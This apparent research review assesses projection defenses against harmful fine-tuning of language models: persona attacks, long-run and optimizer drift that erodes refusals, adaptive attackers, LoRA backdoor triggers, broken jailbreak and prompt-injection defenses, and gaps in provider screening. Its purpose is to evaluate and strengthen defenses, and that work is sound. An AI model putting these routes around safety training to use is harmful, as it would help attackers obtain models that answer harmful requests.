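*Safety Offset Learning* cites evidence that misalignment can spread well beyond a narrow training task, and that models can pick up behavioral traits from seemingly unrelated data. It also describes several attacks in which every training example looks harmless, but the model still stops refusing harmful requests.

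### Tests with harmless data

Some projection defenses have been tested directly on harmless data. In the table, the percentages for Safe LoRA are the share of answers without a refusal phrase, and the others are the share that a classifier marked as harmful. The table includes AsFT for comparison, although it penalizes part of the update instead of deleting it.

| Defense | Model | Training data | Before | No defense | With defense |
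|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 3.0% | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Safe LoRA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | 6.4% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Math | 2.4% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Math | 2.4% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| SPF | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |

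Safe LoRA's most impressive-looking result, on Alpaca, overstates the danger that the method removed. The undefended model's average harmfulness was only 2.25 on the five-point scale, so at most 31% of its answers could have been rated 5. Many of the answers without a refusal phrase must have been fairly harmless.

It is also unclear how much of the Alpaca training survived the projection. The original model scored 6.31 out of 10 for conversation quality, and the model fine-tuned without Safe LoRA scored 5.06. With Safe LoRA, the score was 5.62 in one of the paper's tables and 6.35 in another. A score of 6.35 would be expected if the projection had largely undone the fine-tuning. Alpaca has no separate task to test, so the scores can't show whether the model kept what it learned.

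The summary data give a better test, because the original Llama 2 model was poor at that task. Its score rose from 34% to 51% with Safe LoRA and to 50% with undefended LoRA. The safety figures correspond to 32 unrefused requests out of 330 without the defense, 13 with it, and 10 before training. The projection therefore preserved most of the model's safety without hurting task performance. But Safe LoRA's developers projected the same number of layers as they had for the poisoned version of the dataset, instead of using the threshold to set the number. This may explain why Safe LoRA helped here but had no effect in the GuardSpace comparison. A provider would have to choose the number of layers without knowing whether the data were poisoned. On Llama 3, the summary data did almost no damage, so that test provides little evidence about the defense.

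GuardSpace's result is consistent with the expectation that null-space projection should preserve safety when the fine-tuning data are harmless. If the test had 250 prompts, as the percentages suggest, 6 answers were unsafe before fine-tuning, 22 after fine-tuning without the defense, and 7 with it. The 15-answer gap is unlikely to be chance, and accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace (26.0%) than with LoRA (24.6%). But the test is mild, since undefended training raised HS by only 6.4 percentage points. Harmless data that do more damage, such as the database queries Zhang and colleagues used, would be a stronger test.

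None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker. The customers' data were standard datasets, and nobody chose the examples for the damage they would do or for their effect on the projection.

### Tests with identity-shifting data

Safe LoRA uses harmful and benign data from Qi and colleagues but doesn't test identity-shifting data. It acknowledges that attackers who know the method might find a way around it. The main comparisons for GuardSpace, SafeGrad and SPF also use explicitly harmful data, ordinary tasks or a mixture of the two. We therefore have to infer from how these methods work whether they would withstand identity-shifting data.

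*LoX* (2025) does report results against identity-shifting data, but its method doesn't project updates. Before the customer's training begins, LoX moves the model's weights further along a few main directions of the change that alignment made. The table shows the attack success rate in three runs on Llama-2-7B. SafeInstr mixes refusals into the customer's data.

| Defense | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
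|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 78% | 90% | 84.3% |
| LoX | 12% | 38% | 77% | 42.3% |
| SafeInstr | 23% | 10% | 9% | 14.0% |

LoX halved the average, but one run was nearly as bad as having no defense. The three runs varied so much that the standard error of the mean is about 19 points, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. In another setting with a smaller dataset, LoX raised the average from 69.3% to 81.3%. A half-strength version of LoX also made the larger-dataset model worse, at 97.6%. On Mistral, LoX lowered the average in both settings.

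Strengthening a model along the alignment directions didn't reliably protect it from a persona, which is a concern for defenses that rely on those directions, as Safe LoRA and AsFT do. Those two instead use the directions to restrict the customer's update, so they might do better or worse. SafeInstr's lower and steadier scores are consistent with the finding of Qi and colleagues that a few refusals help a lot against identity-shifting data. If that holds for SafeGrad, its added alignment gradient may protect against a persona more than its projection does.

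The spread between runs also makes a single good result hard to trust. With no defense, three runs on Mistral gave attack success rates of 68%, 0% and 42%. Someone who tested a projection once and saw 0% could easily have credited the defense.

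## Does the protection last through a long training run?

SafeGrad and SPF project the gradient one training step at a time, but a fine-tuning run can have thousands of steps. Even if the projection is exact at every step, the alignment loss can rise over the run because the loss surface is curved and the optimizer alters the gradient after the projection.

### Small rises add up

Let *a* be the gradient of the alignment loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A small step Δ changes the loss by about

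a·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

A projected step is Δ = −ηg′ with g′·a = 0. The a·Δ term is therefore zero, and the change is

½ η² g′ᵀHg′

This is tiny for a single step, because η is small and squared. But it is positive wherever the loss curves upward along g′, and each step adds its own contribution. Over T steps, the total is about

½ η² (g′₁ᵀH₁g′₁ + … + g′_TᵀH_Tg′_T)

where the subscripts number the steps.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its alignment loss is ½(u² + v²). The model starts at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5 and the gradient points along u. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient takes it to (1, 0.1). The provider recomputes the gradient after each step, and the next step is again 0.1 long and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the origin. After 100 steps the squared distance has grown from 1 to 2 and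 the loss has doubled to 1.0, even though the projection was exact at every step.

Shorter steps reduce the problem. A thousand steps of length 0.01 cover the same total distance but raise the loss only to 0.55. Recomputing the gradient matters even more. If the provider had computed the gradient once and kept it fixed, the model would have moved in a straight line to (1, 10), where the loss is 50.5, whatever the step size. SafeGrad and SPF both recompute the gradient at every step.

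The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for SPF also grows with the number of steps if the learning rate is fixed. Their convergence theorem, however, uses a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. A run four times as long then has half the learning rate, and the whole bound halves if the customer's loss falls by as much as in the shorter run. A provider could therefore compensate for a longer run by lowering the learning rate, but only if the customer doesn't control it.

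The alignment gradient that SafeGrad adds limits this accumulation. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 1, this gradient shrinks the distance from the origin by a tenth at each step, while the customer's update still adds 0.01 to the squared distance. So the squared distance settles near 0.053 and the loss near 0.026, however long the run lasts. SPF has nothing comparable that pulls the model back toward its starting behavior.

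### The optimizer can undo the projection

Both methods pass the projected gradient to AdamW, and its rescaling can turn a harmless step into one that raises the alignment loss. Suppose the alignment gradient is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), so the two are at right angles. If the first weight's recent gradients have been ten times as large as the second's, AdamW divides the entries by 10 and 1, which gives (0.1, −1). A descent step goes the opposite way and changes the alignment loss by

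−η × (0.1×1 − 1×1) = +0.9η

The loss rises even though the projection was exact. The rise per step is proportional to the learning rate η rather than η², so lowering η doesn't help if the run takes proportionally more steps.

The error can also help. Dividing by 1 and 10 instead gives (1, −0.1), and the same step lowers the loss by 0.9η. Whether the error helps or hurts depends on the gradient history, much of which comes from the customer's data. It isn't clear whether an attacker could control this reliably, especially without knowing the safety sample.

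AdamW also averages each gradient with earlier ones. In the SPF experiments, the newest gradient got half the weight. The other half went to gradients that SPF had projected against earlier alignment gradients, which may point in slightly different directions from the current alignment gradient.

The published SPF algorithm projects the gradient, but a provider could avoid both effects by projecting the optimizer's finished step instead. Removing the component of (0.1, −1) along (1, 1) leaves (0.55, −0.55), which is again at right angles to the alignment gradient. Only the curvature term would then remain.

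GuardSpace avoids the optimizer problem because its projector is part of the layer. An exact null space also eliminates the curvature term on stored prompts. If the null space is approximate, the error grows with the size of the update, which is usually larger in a longer run.

### Refusals can fail late in a run

These arguments show that errors can build up, but not how large they become in a real model. Lu and colleagues provide the clearest examples of safety failing late in training, though they studied constraints other than projection.

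In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained for 600 steps on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the distance between its current weights and the safe ones. HS rose from 8 to 73 in this run, while the distance stayed close to 0.9. Training the same model on 500 movie reviews without the penalty moved its weights by more than 2, over twice as far as the harmful training that removed its refusals.

The weights could have changed considerably between steps 60 and 600 while staying the same distance from the safe model, because two points that are both 0.9 from a center can be up to 1.8 apart. Lu and colleagues believe this happened.

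They then repeated the test with a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations, measured at every layer. HS rose from 12 to 59 while the average change stayed at about 35. The paper's text gives the interval as steps 120 to 480, but the figure caption gives it as 120 to 600. The average over layers could stay the same while individual layers changed, and a representation can change direction without moving farther from its original position.

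Both tests used penalties, which the customer's loss can outweigh, so they don't show that a projection would fail in the same way. Short tests can also be misleading. Someone who stopped the distance test at step 60 would have seen an HS of 8 and might have concluded that the constraint worked.

The same happened with published defenses. Lu and colleagues trained models for up to 50 passes through a dataset of movie reviews in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. With the existing defenses they tested, HS rose above 30 within 10 passes, and in some cases as early as the fifth. In the paper's main comparison, after 20 passes on the same kind of data, HS was 52.5 with Lisa, 61.4 with Vaccine and 59.8 with Booster, compared with 67.8 without a defense.

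Lisa, Vaccine and Booster are not projection defenses. Lisa penalizes distance from the safe weights during fine-tuning. The other two prepare the model before fine-tuning, Vaccine so that it keeps refusing when its internal representations are disturbed, and Booster so that a harmful training step makes less progress. The paper attributes the failure of all three to the many alternative routes through weight space that its random-subspace experiment was meant to demonstrate.

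### Six more defenses under continued training

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether defenses survive a longer attack. It covered methods that a developer applies before releasing a model's weights. Some train the model to keep refusing under small disturbances, some prepare it for an attack by simulating a short one, and others try to make harmful training damage the model's general abilities.

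They applied six of these defenses to four models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They ran the training at three learning rates, each time for three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions and had an automated judge rate its answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for the request.

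All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, by 0.372 on average. In most runs, harmfulness was already rising during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. After three passes with Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

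Not every run was useful to the attacker. Some increases in harmfulness were very small, the smallest being 0.022. A defense called VAA kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but it had reduced the model's general accuracy from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack began. With VAA on a Qwen model, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is close to guessing because most of the questions had four options. With Vaccine on Llama 2, the attacker achieved both goals at the highest learning rate, as harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and accuracy improved.

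Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defense prepares for a limited version of the attacker, such as a small disturbance or a short simulated attack, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. That explanation only partly applies to projection defenses, which act at every step of the customer's training. But the safety sample also covers only some of what an attacker might do. If harmful training makes progress in ways the sample doesn't cover, a longer run gives that progress more time to grow.

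Each run used only one random seed, and all runs used the same harmful data. The attack adapted to the defenses only by training for longer, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what a determined attacker could do.

### How long have projection defenses been tested?

The GuardSpace and SPF tests look longer or shorter depending on whether one counts passes through the data or training steps, because a pass through a small dataset with large batches takes only a few steps. The table gives approximate step counts, calculated from each test's dataset size and batch size.

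| Test | Training examples | Passes | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, when existing defenses had passed HS 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 310 | 0.00001 |
| Lu and colleagues, full run | 1,000 | 50 | 1,560 | 0.00001 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 | 3 | 3,375 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| GuardSpace | 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| SPF, harmful data | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.00002 |

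The GuardSpace row assumes that GuardSpace used the same training schedule as the paper's LoRA baseline. The SPF row assumes that SPF's long-training test ran for 20 passes, like the paper's test of other defenses.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* plots the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from GuardSpace after each of eight training passes. With the projector, the share stayed close to its minimum throughout. Without the projector, it rose above 20% after six or seven passes. The two versions therefore differed substantially only near the end, and the plot doesn't show what happens after the eighth pass.

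Still, this test is more demanding than "eight epochs" suggests. On the schedule above, GuardSpace, at five times the learning rate, stayed safe for about three times as many steps as Lisa, Vaccine and Booster took to exceed HS 30. The comparison is rough, because the papers used different models and adapted different parts of them. An exact null space would also produce a flat curve for stored prompts, and the test prompts came from a different collection than the ones used to build the projector. But a run of 3,375 steps would better test whether small errors outside the safety sample keep growing.

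Zhang and colleagues report that with SPF, the share of harmful answers "quickly approaches 0.0" on every dataset during deep fine-tuning, meaning many passes through the data. They also ran other defenses for up to 20 passes. The table shows the share of harmful answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 1.5%.

| Defense | Harmful data: 5 / 10 / 20 passes | Database queries: 5 / 10 / 20 passes |
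|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% / 97.6% / 100% | 28.5% / 36.4% / 45.0% |
| Refusals mixed into the data | 25.4% / 36.3% / 64.7% | 20.0% / 28.0% / 38.5% |
| Lisa | 12.0% / 26.5% / 55.8% | 14.8% / 21.2% / 32.4% |

Long runs are therefore a problem for honest customers too. Someone who trains for 20 passes to improve a database assistant can end up with a model that answers nearly half of harmful requests, even if they uploaded nothing harmful.

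SPF's claim fits its results for harmless data but not for harmful data. After five passes on math problems or database queries, all three models gave fewer harmful answers than before. After five passes on harmful data, all three were slightly above their starting levels. Qwen, for example, went from 12.1% to 12.4%. Mistral could have fallen from 24.0% to nearly zero only if further training on purely harmful answers had removed most of its harmful behavior.

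Customer updates that happen to agree with the safety gradient are unlikely to be the cause here, because the harmful gradient conflicts strongly with the safety gradient. The five-pass results support the more modest conclusion that SPF roughly preserves the starting level of safety on harmful data.

The harmful-data run was also very short. With 100 examples and a batch size of 64, each pass takes two steps, so 20 passes take only about 40. That was enough to break the undefended model completely, so SPF clearly prevented serious damage. But it left little time for curvature or optimizer errors to accumulate. The runs on math problems were much longer, at about 2,300 steps for 20 passes, but that data does far less damage. A harmful dataset large enough for a few thousand steps would test the claim properly.

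The clearest warning about SafeGrad is that it failed when Chen and colleagues retested it. They used a higher learning rate, which would have increased both the curvature error and the optimizer error, but their tests also differed from the original ones in other ways.

### Does anchoring the output hold better?

If small errors accumulate during a run, a defense could keep correcting the model's output instead of restricting how training changes the weights. Lu and colleagues propose Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) to do this at the last layer.

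A language model scores each possible next token t by taking the dot product of its final hidden state h with a fixed list of numbers for that token, w_t:

score(t) = h·w_t

Training can change the layers before this point in many ways, but they can affect the next token only through h. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful prompts, called anchors, through the safe model and saves h at the end of each prompt. During fine-tuning, SBR adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

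λ × average of ‖h_current − h_saved‖²

The average is over the anchors. The penalty is zero at the start and grows as the current states move away from the saved ones, so its gradient moves them back toward the saved ones. This gradient resembles the alignment gradient that SafeGrad adds, but it acts on the hidden state instead of the token probabilities.

In the main tests, a tenth of the training data was harmful and the provider used eight anchors. Across four legitimate tasks, HS averaged 5.68, compared with 70.70 without a defense, while average task performance was about the same (78.2% and 78.1%). HS also stayed low throughout the 50-pass run in which the other defenses failed. Even a single anchor reduced HS to about 6.

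The penalty works much better at the last layer, layer 32, than at earlier ones. Lu and colleagues found that HS was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32. They argue that when the penalty fixes the state at an intermediate layer, training can use later layers to rebuild the harmful answer. This is less of a concern for GuardSpace, which restricts the updates to every layer it adapts, so on stored prompts the later adapters can't rebuild the harmful answer.

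SBR adds little training time. With eight anchors, training took 1.07 times as long as usual, and with larger sets it took 1.18 to 1.39 times as long. The penalty needs to be strong enough, since HS was high when the penalty weight λ was 5 or less and low when it was 10 or more. Raising λ from 50 to 200 reduced HS from 5.8 to 4.1 but also lowered accuracy on movie reviews from 94.2% to 92.9%.

However, SBR has no guarantee like the one an exact null space would give GuardSpace. Its penalty allows some movement if that lowers the customer's loss enough. The penalty also applies only to the state at the end of each anchor prompt, which determines the first token of the reply. In longer runs by Zhang and colleagues, the protection from a constraint on the first few output tokens eroded, so working close to the output doesn't guarantee lasting protection. Safety can also decline despite continued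 safety training, as it did in the models with refusals mixed into their data.

Lu and colleagues didn't test SBR against an attacker who knew about it. They raised the poison ratio to 0.3, where HS was 7.3 for Llama, 6.2 for Qwen and 10.3 for Gemma, but the harmful examples were still of the same kind. The anchors and the attack data also covered similar topics, such as making a bomb, although the provider's prompts weren't copies of the attacker's.

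An adaptive attacker might add a persona to harmful requests, which could move their final hidden states far from any anchor. The penalty would then measure little drift while the model learned to comply under that persona.

One experiment offers some evidence against this. Lu and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a particular trigger. On requests with the trigger, HS was 65.7 without a defense and 4.7 with SBR, even though none of the candidate anchors contained the trigger. So the protection wasn't limited to requests in the exact form of the anchors. But the trigger was a single word at the end of a request, which probably changes the hidden state much less than a persona would.

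## How should robustness be tested, and what has been tested so far?

Yi and colleagues test what they call "a more determined adversary" by raising the poison ratio from 5% to 25%, but this adversary would upload the same file whatever defense the provider used. Research on other machine-learning defenses suggests that such tests reveal little about an attacker who responds to the defense.

### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

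Much of this experience comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others. The defenses had looked stronger than they were because the original tests used fixed attacks or attacks with little computing power.

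Nasr and colleagues then showed that defenses for language models have the same problem. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

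The attacks were not especially novel. In each automated attack, a program tried a prompt, scored the model's response and used the score to choose the next prompt. Some versions used reinforcement learning and others a genetic algorithm. Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model focused on the user's task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

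These results don't show that projection defenses will fail, because Nasr and colleagues attacked models through prompts, while harmful fine-tuning changes the weights. An attacker can try thousands of prompts with little compute, but each new training file needs a training run. GuardSpace also has a guarantee for its stored prompts if its null space is exact, and the 12 defenses may not have had one. An adaptive test should therefore concentrate on what the guarantee doesn't cover, such as unfamiliar prompts and later tokens.

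The computing needed for extra training runs is not much of an obstacle either. Yi and colleagues report that a 1,000-step run with SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of graphics memory, compared with 7.3 for undefended training. At that rate, testing 100 different training files would take about 2,800 gigabyte-hours, or at least 35 hours on the 80-gigabyte card they used. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary GPUs.

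### What the projection papers tested

The table compares the main poisoning tests of SafeGrad, by Yi and colleagues, and of GuardSpace, in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*.

| | SafeGrad | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge of the defense | Not used | Not used |
| Source of harmful training data | An expanded version of BeaverTails | A separate corpus of harmful examples |
| Source of the safety sample | The same expanded version of BeaverTails | AdvBench for the starting values; a different collection for the projector |
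| Poison ratios | 5% to 25% | 0% to 20% |
| Training length | 1,000 examples, 10 passes | 1,000 examples, 10 passes on the LoRA baseline's schedule |
| Number of random seeds | Not given in the main text | Not given |
| Harmful test prompts | 1,000 from BeaverTails | Unfamiliar malicious prompts, apparently 250 |
| Adaptive attacker | None | None |

GuardSpace's test has stricter requirements for where the data come from, while SafeGrad's larger test set gives more precise scores. The main tests of SPF, SPARD and Safe LoRA also used fixed data chosen without regard to the defense.

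Comparisons between projection methods also have gaps. SaLoRA, an earlier method, keeps the features added by an adapter at right angles to the model's original safety features. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports that an attempt to reproduce SaLoRA performed worse than all the other baselines, but it omits the results. SaLoRA may be fragile, or the reproduction may have been poorly tuned, and readers can't tell which without the scores and settings.

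### Tests with attackers who adapt

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* comes closest to an adaptive test of a projection defense for refusals. The model kept most of its refusals, but shrinking the update worked about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the projection found the right directions.

The setup has strengths that the original projection papers lack. Its basic attack uses between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds per setting, and the harmful training data and test prompts come from different sources. The paper also explicitly presents its tests on mixed data as evidence about accidental contamination, not about an attacker who chooses the share of harmful data.

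A projection has also withstood adaptive attackers in a related problem. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies backdoors in LoRA adapters, where a hidden trigger in the prompt makes the model produce output chosen by the attacker. The defender removes one direction from the finished adapter. In one test, the attacker trained two unrelated backdoors, hoping the defender would have to remove two directions. One trigger produced a computer command 75% of the time, and the other produced a phishing message every time. Removing a single direction reduced both rates to zero and changed the weights by 21%. Removing a second direction raised that change to 32% with no further benefit.

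The same defense also stopped an adapter with five triggers and five kinds of output, and another that the attacker had trained while periodically applying the projection. These are better tests than a higher poison ratio because each attack targets an assumption of the defense. But a backdoor links a narrow trigger to a specific output, which may be why one direction was enough. Harmful fine-tuning weakens refusals across many kinds of request, and it may use directions that legitimate tasks also need.

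Tests of other defenses show which changes an adaptive attacker might try. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) tested existing defenses against harmful requests disguised with three templates that the model hadn't seen during safety training, including a role-play prompt. The templates appeared in both the fine-tuning data and the later requests. The defenses worked well against plain requests, but attack success remained high with all three templates. With one template, it was close to the rate for a model that had received no safety training.

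The fine-tuning defenses that Jiang and Pan name, such as SafeInstr, don't project updates, but their test could be applied directly to SafeGrad or GuardSpace, whose safety samples also consist of particular prompts in a particular form. A separate classifier, trained on undisguised harmful requests, missed at most 1.1% of harmful requests in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and 8.1% in the other. This offers some hope, because it shows that disguised requests still have something in common with plain ones. A projector computed from plain requests may not capture what they share, however, because a classifier needs only a boundary between harmful and harmless requests, while GuardSpace needs the stored activations to span those of the disguised requests.

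Training settings can matter as much as data. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), trains a model in advance against strong simulated attacks. The table shows the average success rate of LoRA attacks on a model trained with PATCHER and on a baseline with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| LoRA rank | Learning rate | Baseline | PATCHER |
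|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00001 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 0.00005 | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| 128 | 0.00001 | 8.9% | 10.3% |

An evaluation should show that the attack succeeds without the defense. At rank 32 and the lower learning rate, the attack barely worked even on the baseline, so PATCHER's excellent score of 0.7% in that setting is almost no evidence about the defense. SafeGrad's tests meet this requirement. They also used a learning rate of 0.00001, but HS reached about 54% without a defense.

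Some settings that seem important matter little. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that modify a model's weights, searches over training settings and records both how harmful the answers become and how much general ability the model loses. Adding two more optimizers to the search produced no stronger LoRA attacks than AdamW had. Increasing the harmful data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7, with a similar loss of ability. The optimizer might matter more against SafeGrad or SPF, because AdamW can turn a projected gradient back toward harm, so tests of those methods should still vary the optimizer.

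### How much can a low score show?

A small test set makes the HS uncertain, even if the attack is well designed. Suppose a model gives 6 unsafe answers to 250 harmful prompts, for an HS of 2.4%. If the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 5.1%, so the true rate could be twice the measured one. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of prompts and unsafe answers.

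| Unsafe answers | Test prompts | HS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% to 3.5% |
| 6 | 250 | 2.4% | 1.1% to 5.1% |
| 9 | 250 | 3.6% | 1.9% to 6.7% |
| 24 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.6% to 3.5% |
| 42 | 1,000 | 4.2% | 3.1% to 5.6% |

If GuardSpace's test set had 250 prompts, the first three rows match its reported scores. Their intervals overlap heavily. The last row matches SafeGrad's score at a poison ratio of 0.25.

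These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts are included in the test. They don't cover classifier errors, differences between training runs, or untested attacks. Testing with a million prompts would give a very precise HS for one training file, but an adaptive attacker would upload a different one.

Robustness tests should repeat the training because results vary between runs. Suppose that one run in ten breaks the model's refusals because of the random order of the data. Three runs would miss the problem 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), while an attacker who submitted ten jobs would have a 65% chance of getting at least one broken model. If three runs show no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 63%. It takes about 30 runs without a failure to bring that limit below 10%.

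*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) improves on single-run tests by training each defended model for 20 passes over poisoned data with three seeds, then reporting the mean and standard deviation. All the methods adapt the same parts of the model, which makes the comparison fairer. But the mean can still hide a serious failure. It did so for LoX, which largely failed in one of its three runs against identity-shifting data. One such failure matters because an attacker can use that model and discard the two safer ones.

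### What a convincing evaluation would include

Researchers who evaluate a projection defense should publish the projector, or the safety sample and code needed to compute it, so that others can check which directions the defense leaves open. For GuardSpace, this includes the cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and Nasr and colleagues do the same.

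A provider might reasonably object that it would keep the safety sample secret in practice. The evaluation would then have to show how hard the sample is to guess. Researchers could test this by building a substitute sample from public datasets, developing the attack against the projector computed from it, and then running the attack against the real projector. If the attack still worked, secrecy would add little protection.

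The harmful test prompts should include kinds of request that aren't in the safety sample, such as those with different topics, languages, formats or personas. With GuardSpace, researchers could also group the prompts by how much of their activations remains after the projection, and report HS for each group. Suppose that HS is 1% on 225 prompts that resemble the sample and 40% on 25 that don't. The overall HS would be only 4.9%, even though an attacker would use prompts like those 25.

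Comparisons between defenses also need to hold usefulness constant. The math results for Gemma-2-9B in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* show why.

| Gemma-2-9B | HS | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.0% | 77.2% |
| LoRA without a defense | 50.0% | 69.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.0% | 77.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 70.2% |

GuardSpace has the lower HS, but Safe LoRA has the higher accuracy. Fine-tuning made the model worse at math, so a customer would have been better off with the original model, and Safe LoRA may have scored well by undoing most of the training. The table therefore can't show which defense offers the better tradeoff. A fairer comparison would use a task that fine-tuning improves, vary the strength of each defense, and compare HS at the same accuracy. Yi and colleagues measured part of this tradeoff for SafeGrad. Raising the weight of the alignment gradient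 to its highest setting lowered HS by one point, but it also lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%.

Researchers should also vary training length, since several other defenses failed only late in a run. The longest run should continue well past the point where the undefended model breaks. Researchers should measure HS throughout, because a single score at the end could miss a model that became harmful and then lost the ability to answer coherently.

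Finally, the evaluation should report the worst result as well as the mean, but researchers need to confirm the worst result with fresh prompts. Suppose they try 20 training files, and the true HS is 2.4% after every one. If they test the model on 250 prompts after each file, there is a better than even chance that at least one file will appear to give an HS of 4.4% or more. Retesting the model trained on that file with 1,000 new prompts would show whether the file exposed a weakness or the first result was due to chance.

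## Why must the provider run the fine-tuning?

A projection is an operation in the training code. SafeGrad, SPF, SPARD and GuardSpace modify each training step, and Safe LoRA edits the update after training ends. None of them leaves anything in the finished weights that would make someone else's training code apply the projection.

### Two update rules

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, G the gradient of the customer's loss, η the learning rate and P a projector like GuardSpace's. The provider applies

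W ← W − ηGP

Someone who has downloaded W can apply

W ← W − ηG

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the model refuses when the output is negative. A harmful prompt produces the activation (0, 1) and W is (0.5, −1), so the output is −1 and the model refuses. P deletes the second coordinate. The training data give G = (−1, −4), and η is 0.5. The provider's rule changes W to (1, −1), so the output stays at −1 and the model still refuses. Without P, the same data change W to (1, 1), so the output becomes 1 and the model complies.

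Sending P along with the model wouldn't protect it, because P is a table of numbers that has no effect unless the training code multiplies by it. GuardSpace does build P into the layer, which computes (W′ + BAP)x, but P restricts only the adapter, so anyone who holds the weights can train W′ directly. Publishing P would also show them which directions the provider protects.

Merging a safely trained adapter into the model also doesn't protect it from later unprojected fine-tuning. If the null space is exact, the merged matrix W′ + BAP still gives the original outputs on the stored prompts, so the model is as safe on those prompts as it was before. But all entries of the merged matrix are trainable, and the earlier projection doesn't restrict later updates. In the example, the merged weights are (1, −1), and one unprojected step with the same gradient changes them to (1.5, 1).

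Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals, so honest users who fine-tune downloaded weights may accidentally make the model less safe, with no projection to limit the damage.

The provider has to keep the weights and a copy of the original model, as well as run the training. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. SafeGrad measures drift from a frozen copy of the model. If the provider made a new copy for each job, the model that had drifted in one job would become the baseline for the next. An HS that rose by two points per job would be 20 points higher after ten jobs, even though no single job looked alarming. The provider could avoid this by using the original model as the reference every time.

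### The provider's other safeguards

A provider that controls the weights and the training code has several other ways to limit harm, such as screening the data before training. Microsoft's Azure documentation, as of March 2025, describes an automatic check that stops a job if the training data contain harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the categories of harm, which helps an honest customer fix the file but also gives an attacker some feedback.

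A provider that runs the fine-tuning can limit the training settings. The learning rate matters most because doubling it doubles the first term of the bound on SPF's safety loss and multiplies the second by eight. Doubling the number of steps only doubles the second term, apart from the effect of any further fall in the customer's loss. Letting customers raise the learning rate freely therefore weakens the provider's guarantee.

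After training, the provider can test the model for harmful answers before anyone uses it, as Microsoft's documentation describes. OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models, judging by *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on its user forum. A customer there complained that a dataset that had passed earlier now produced a model that failed, and a reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, users complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless files as unsafe. These complaints rely on customers' descriptions of their data, so they don't establish how often such errors happen. But they illustrate an advantage of projection, which can remove part of an update and let the customer keep the rest, whereas a screen accepts or rejects the whole job.

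A test has to cover every version of the model the customer can use. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at the end of each training pass and offers the last three. If a provider tested only the final model, a customer could choose an earlier copy that would have failed the test.

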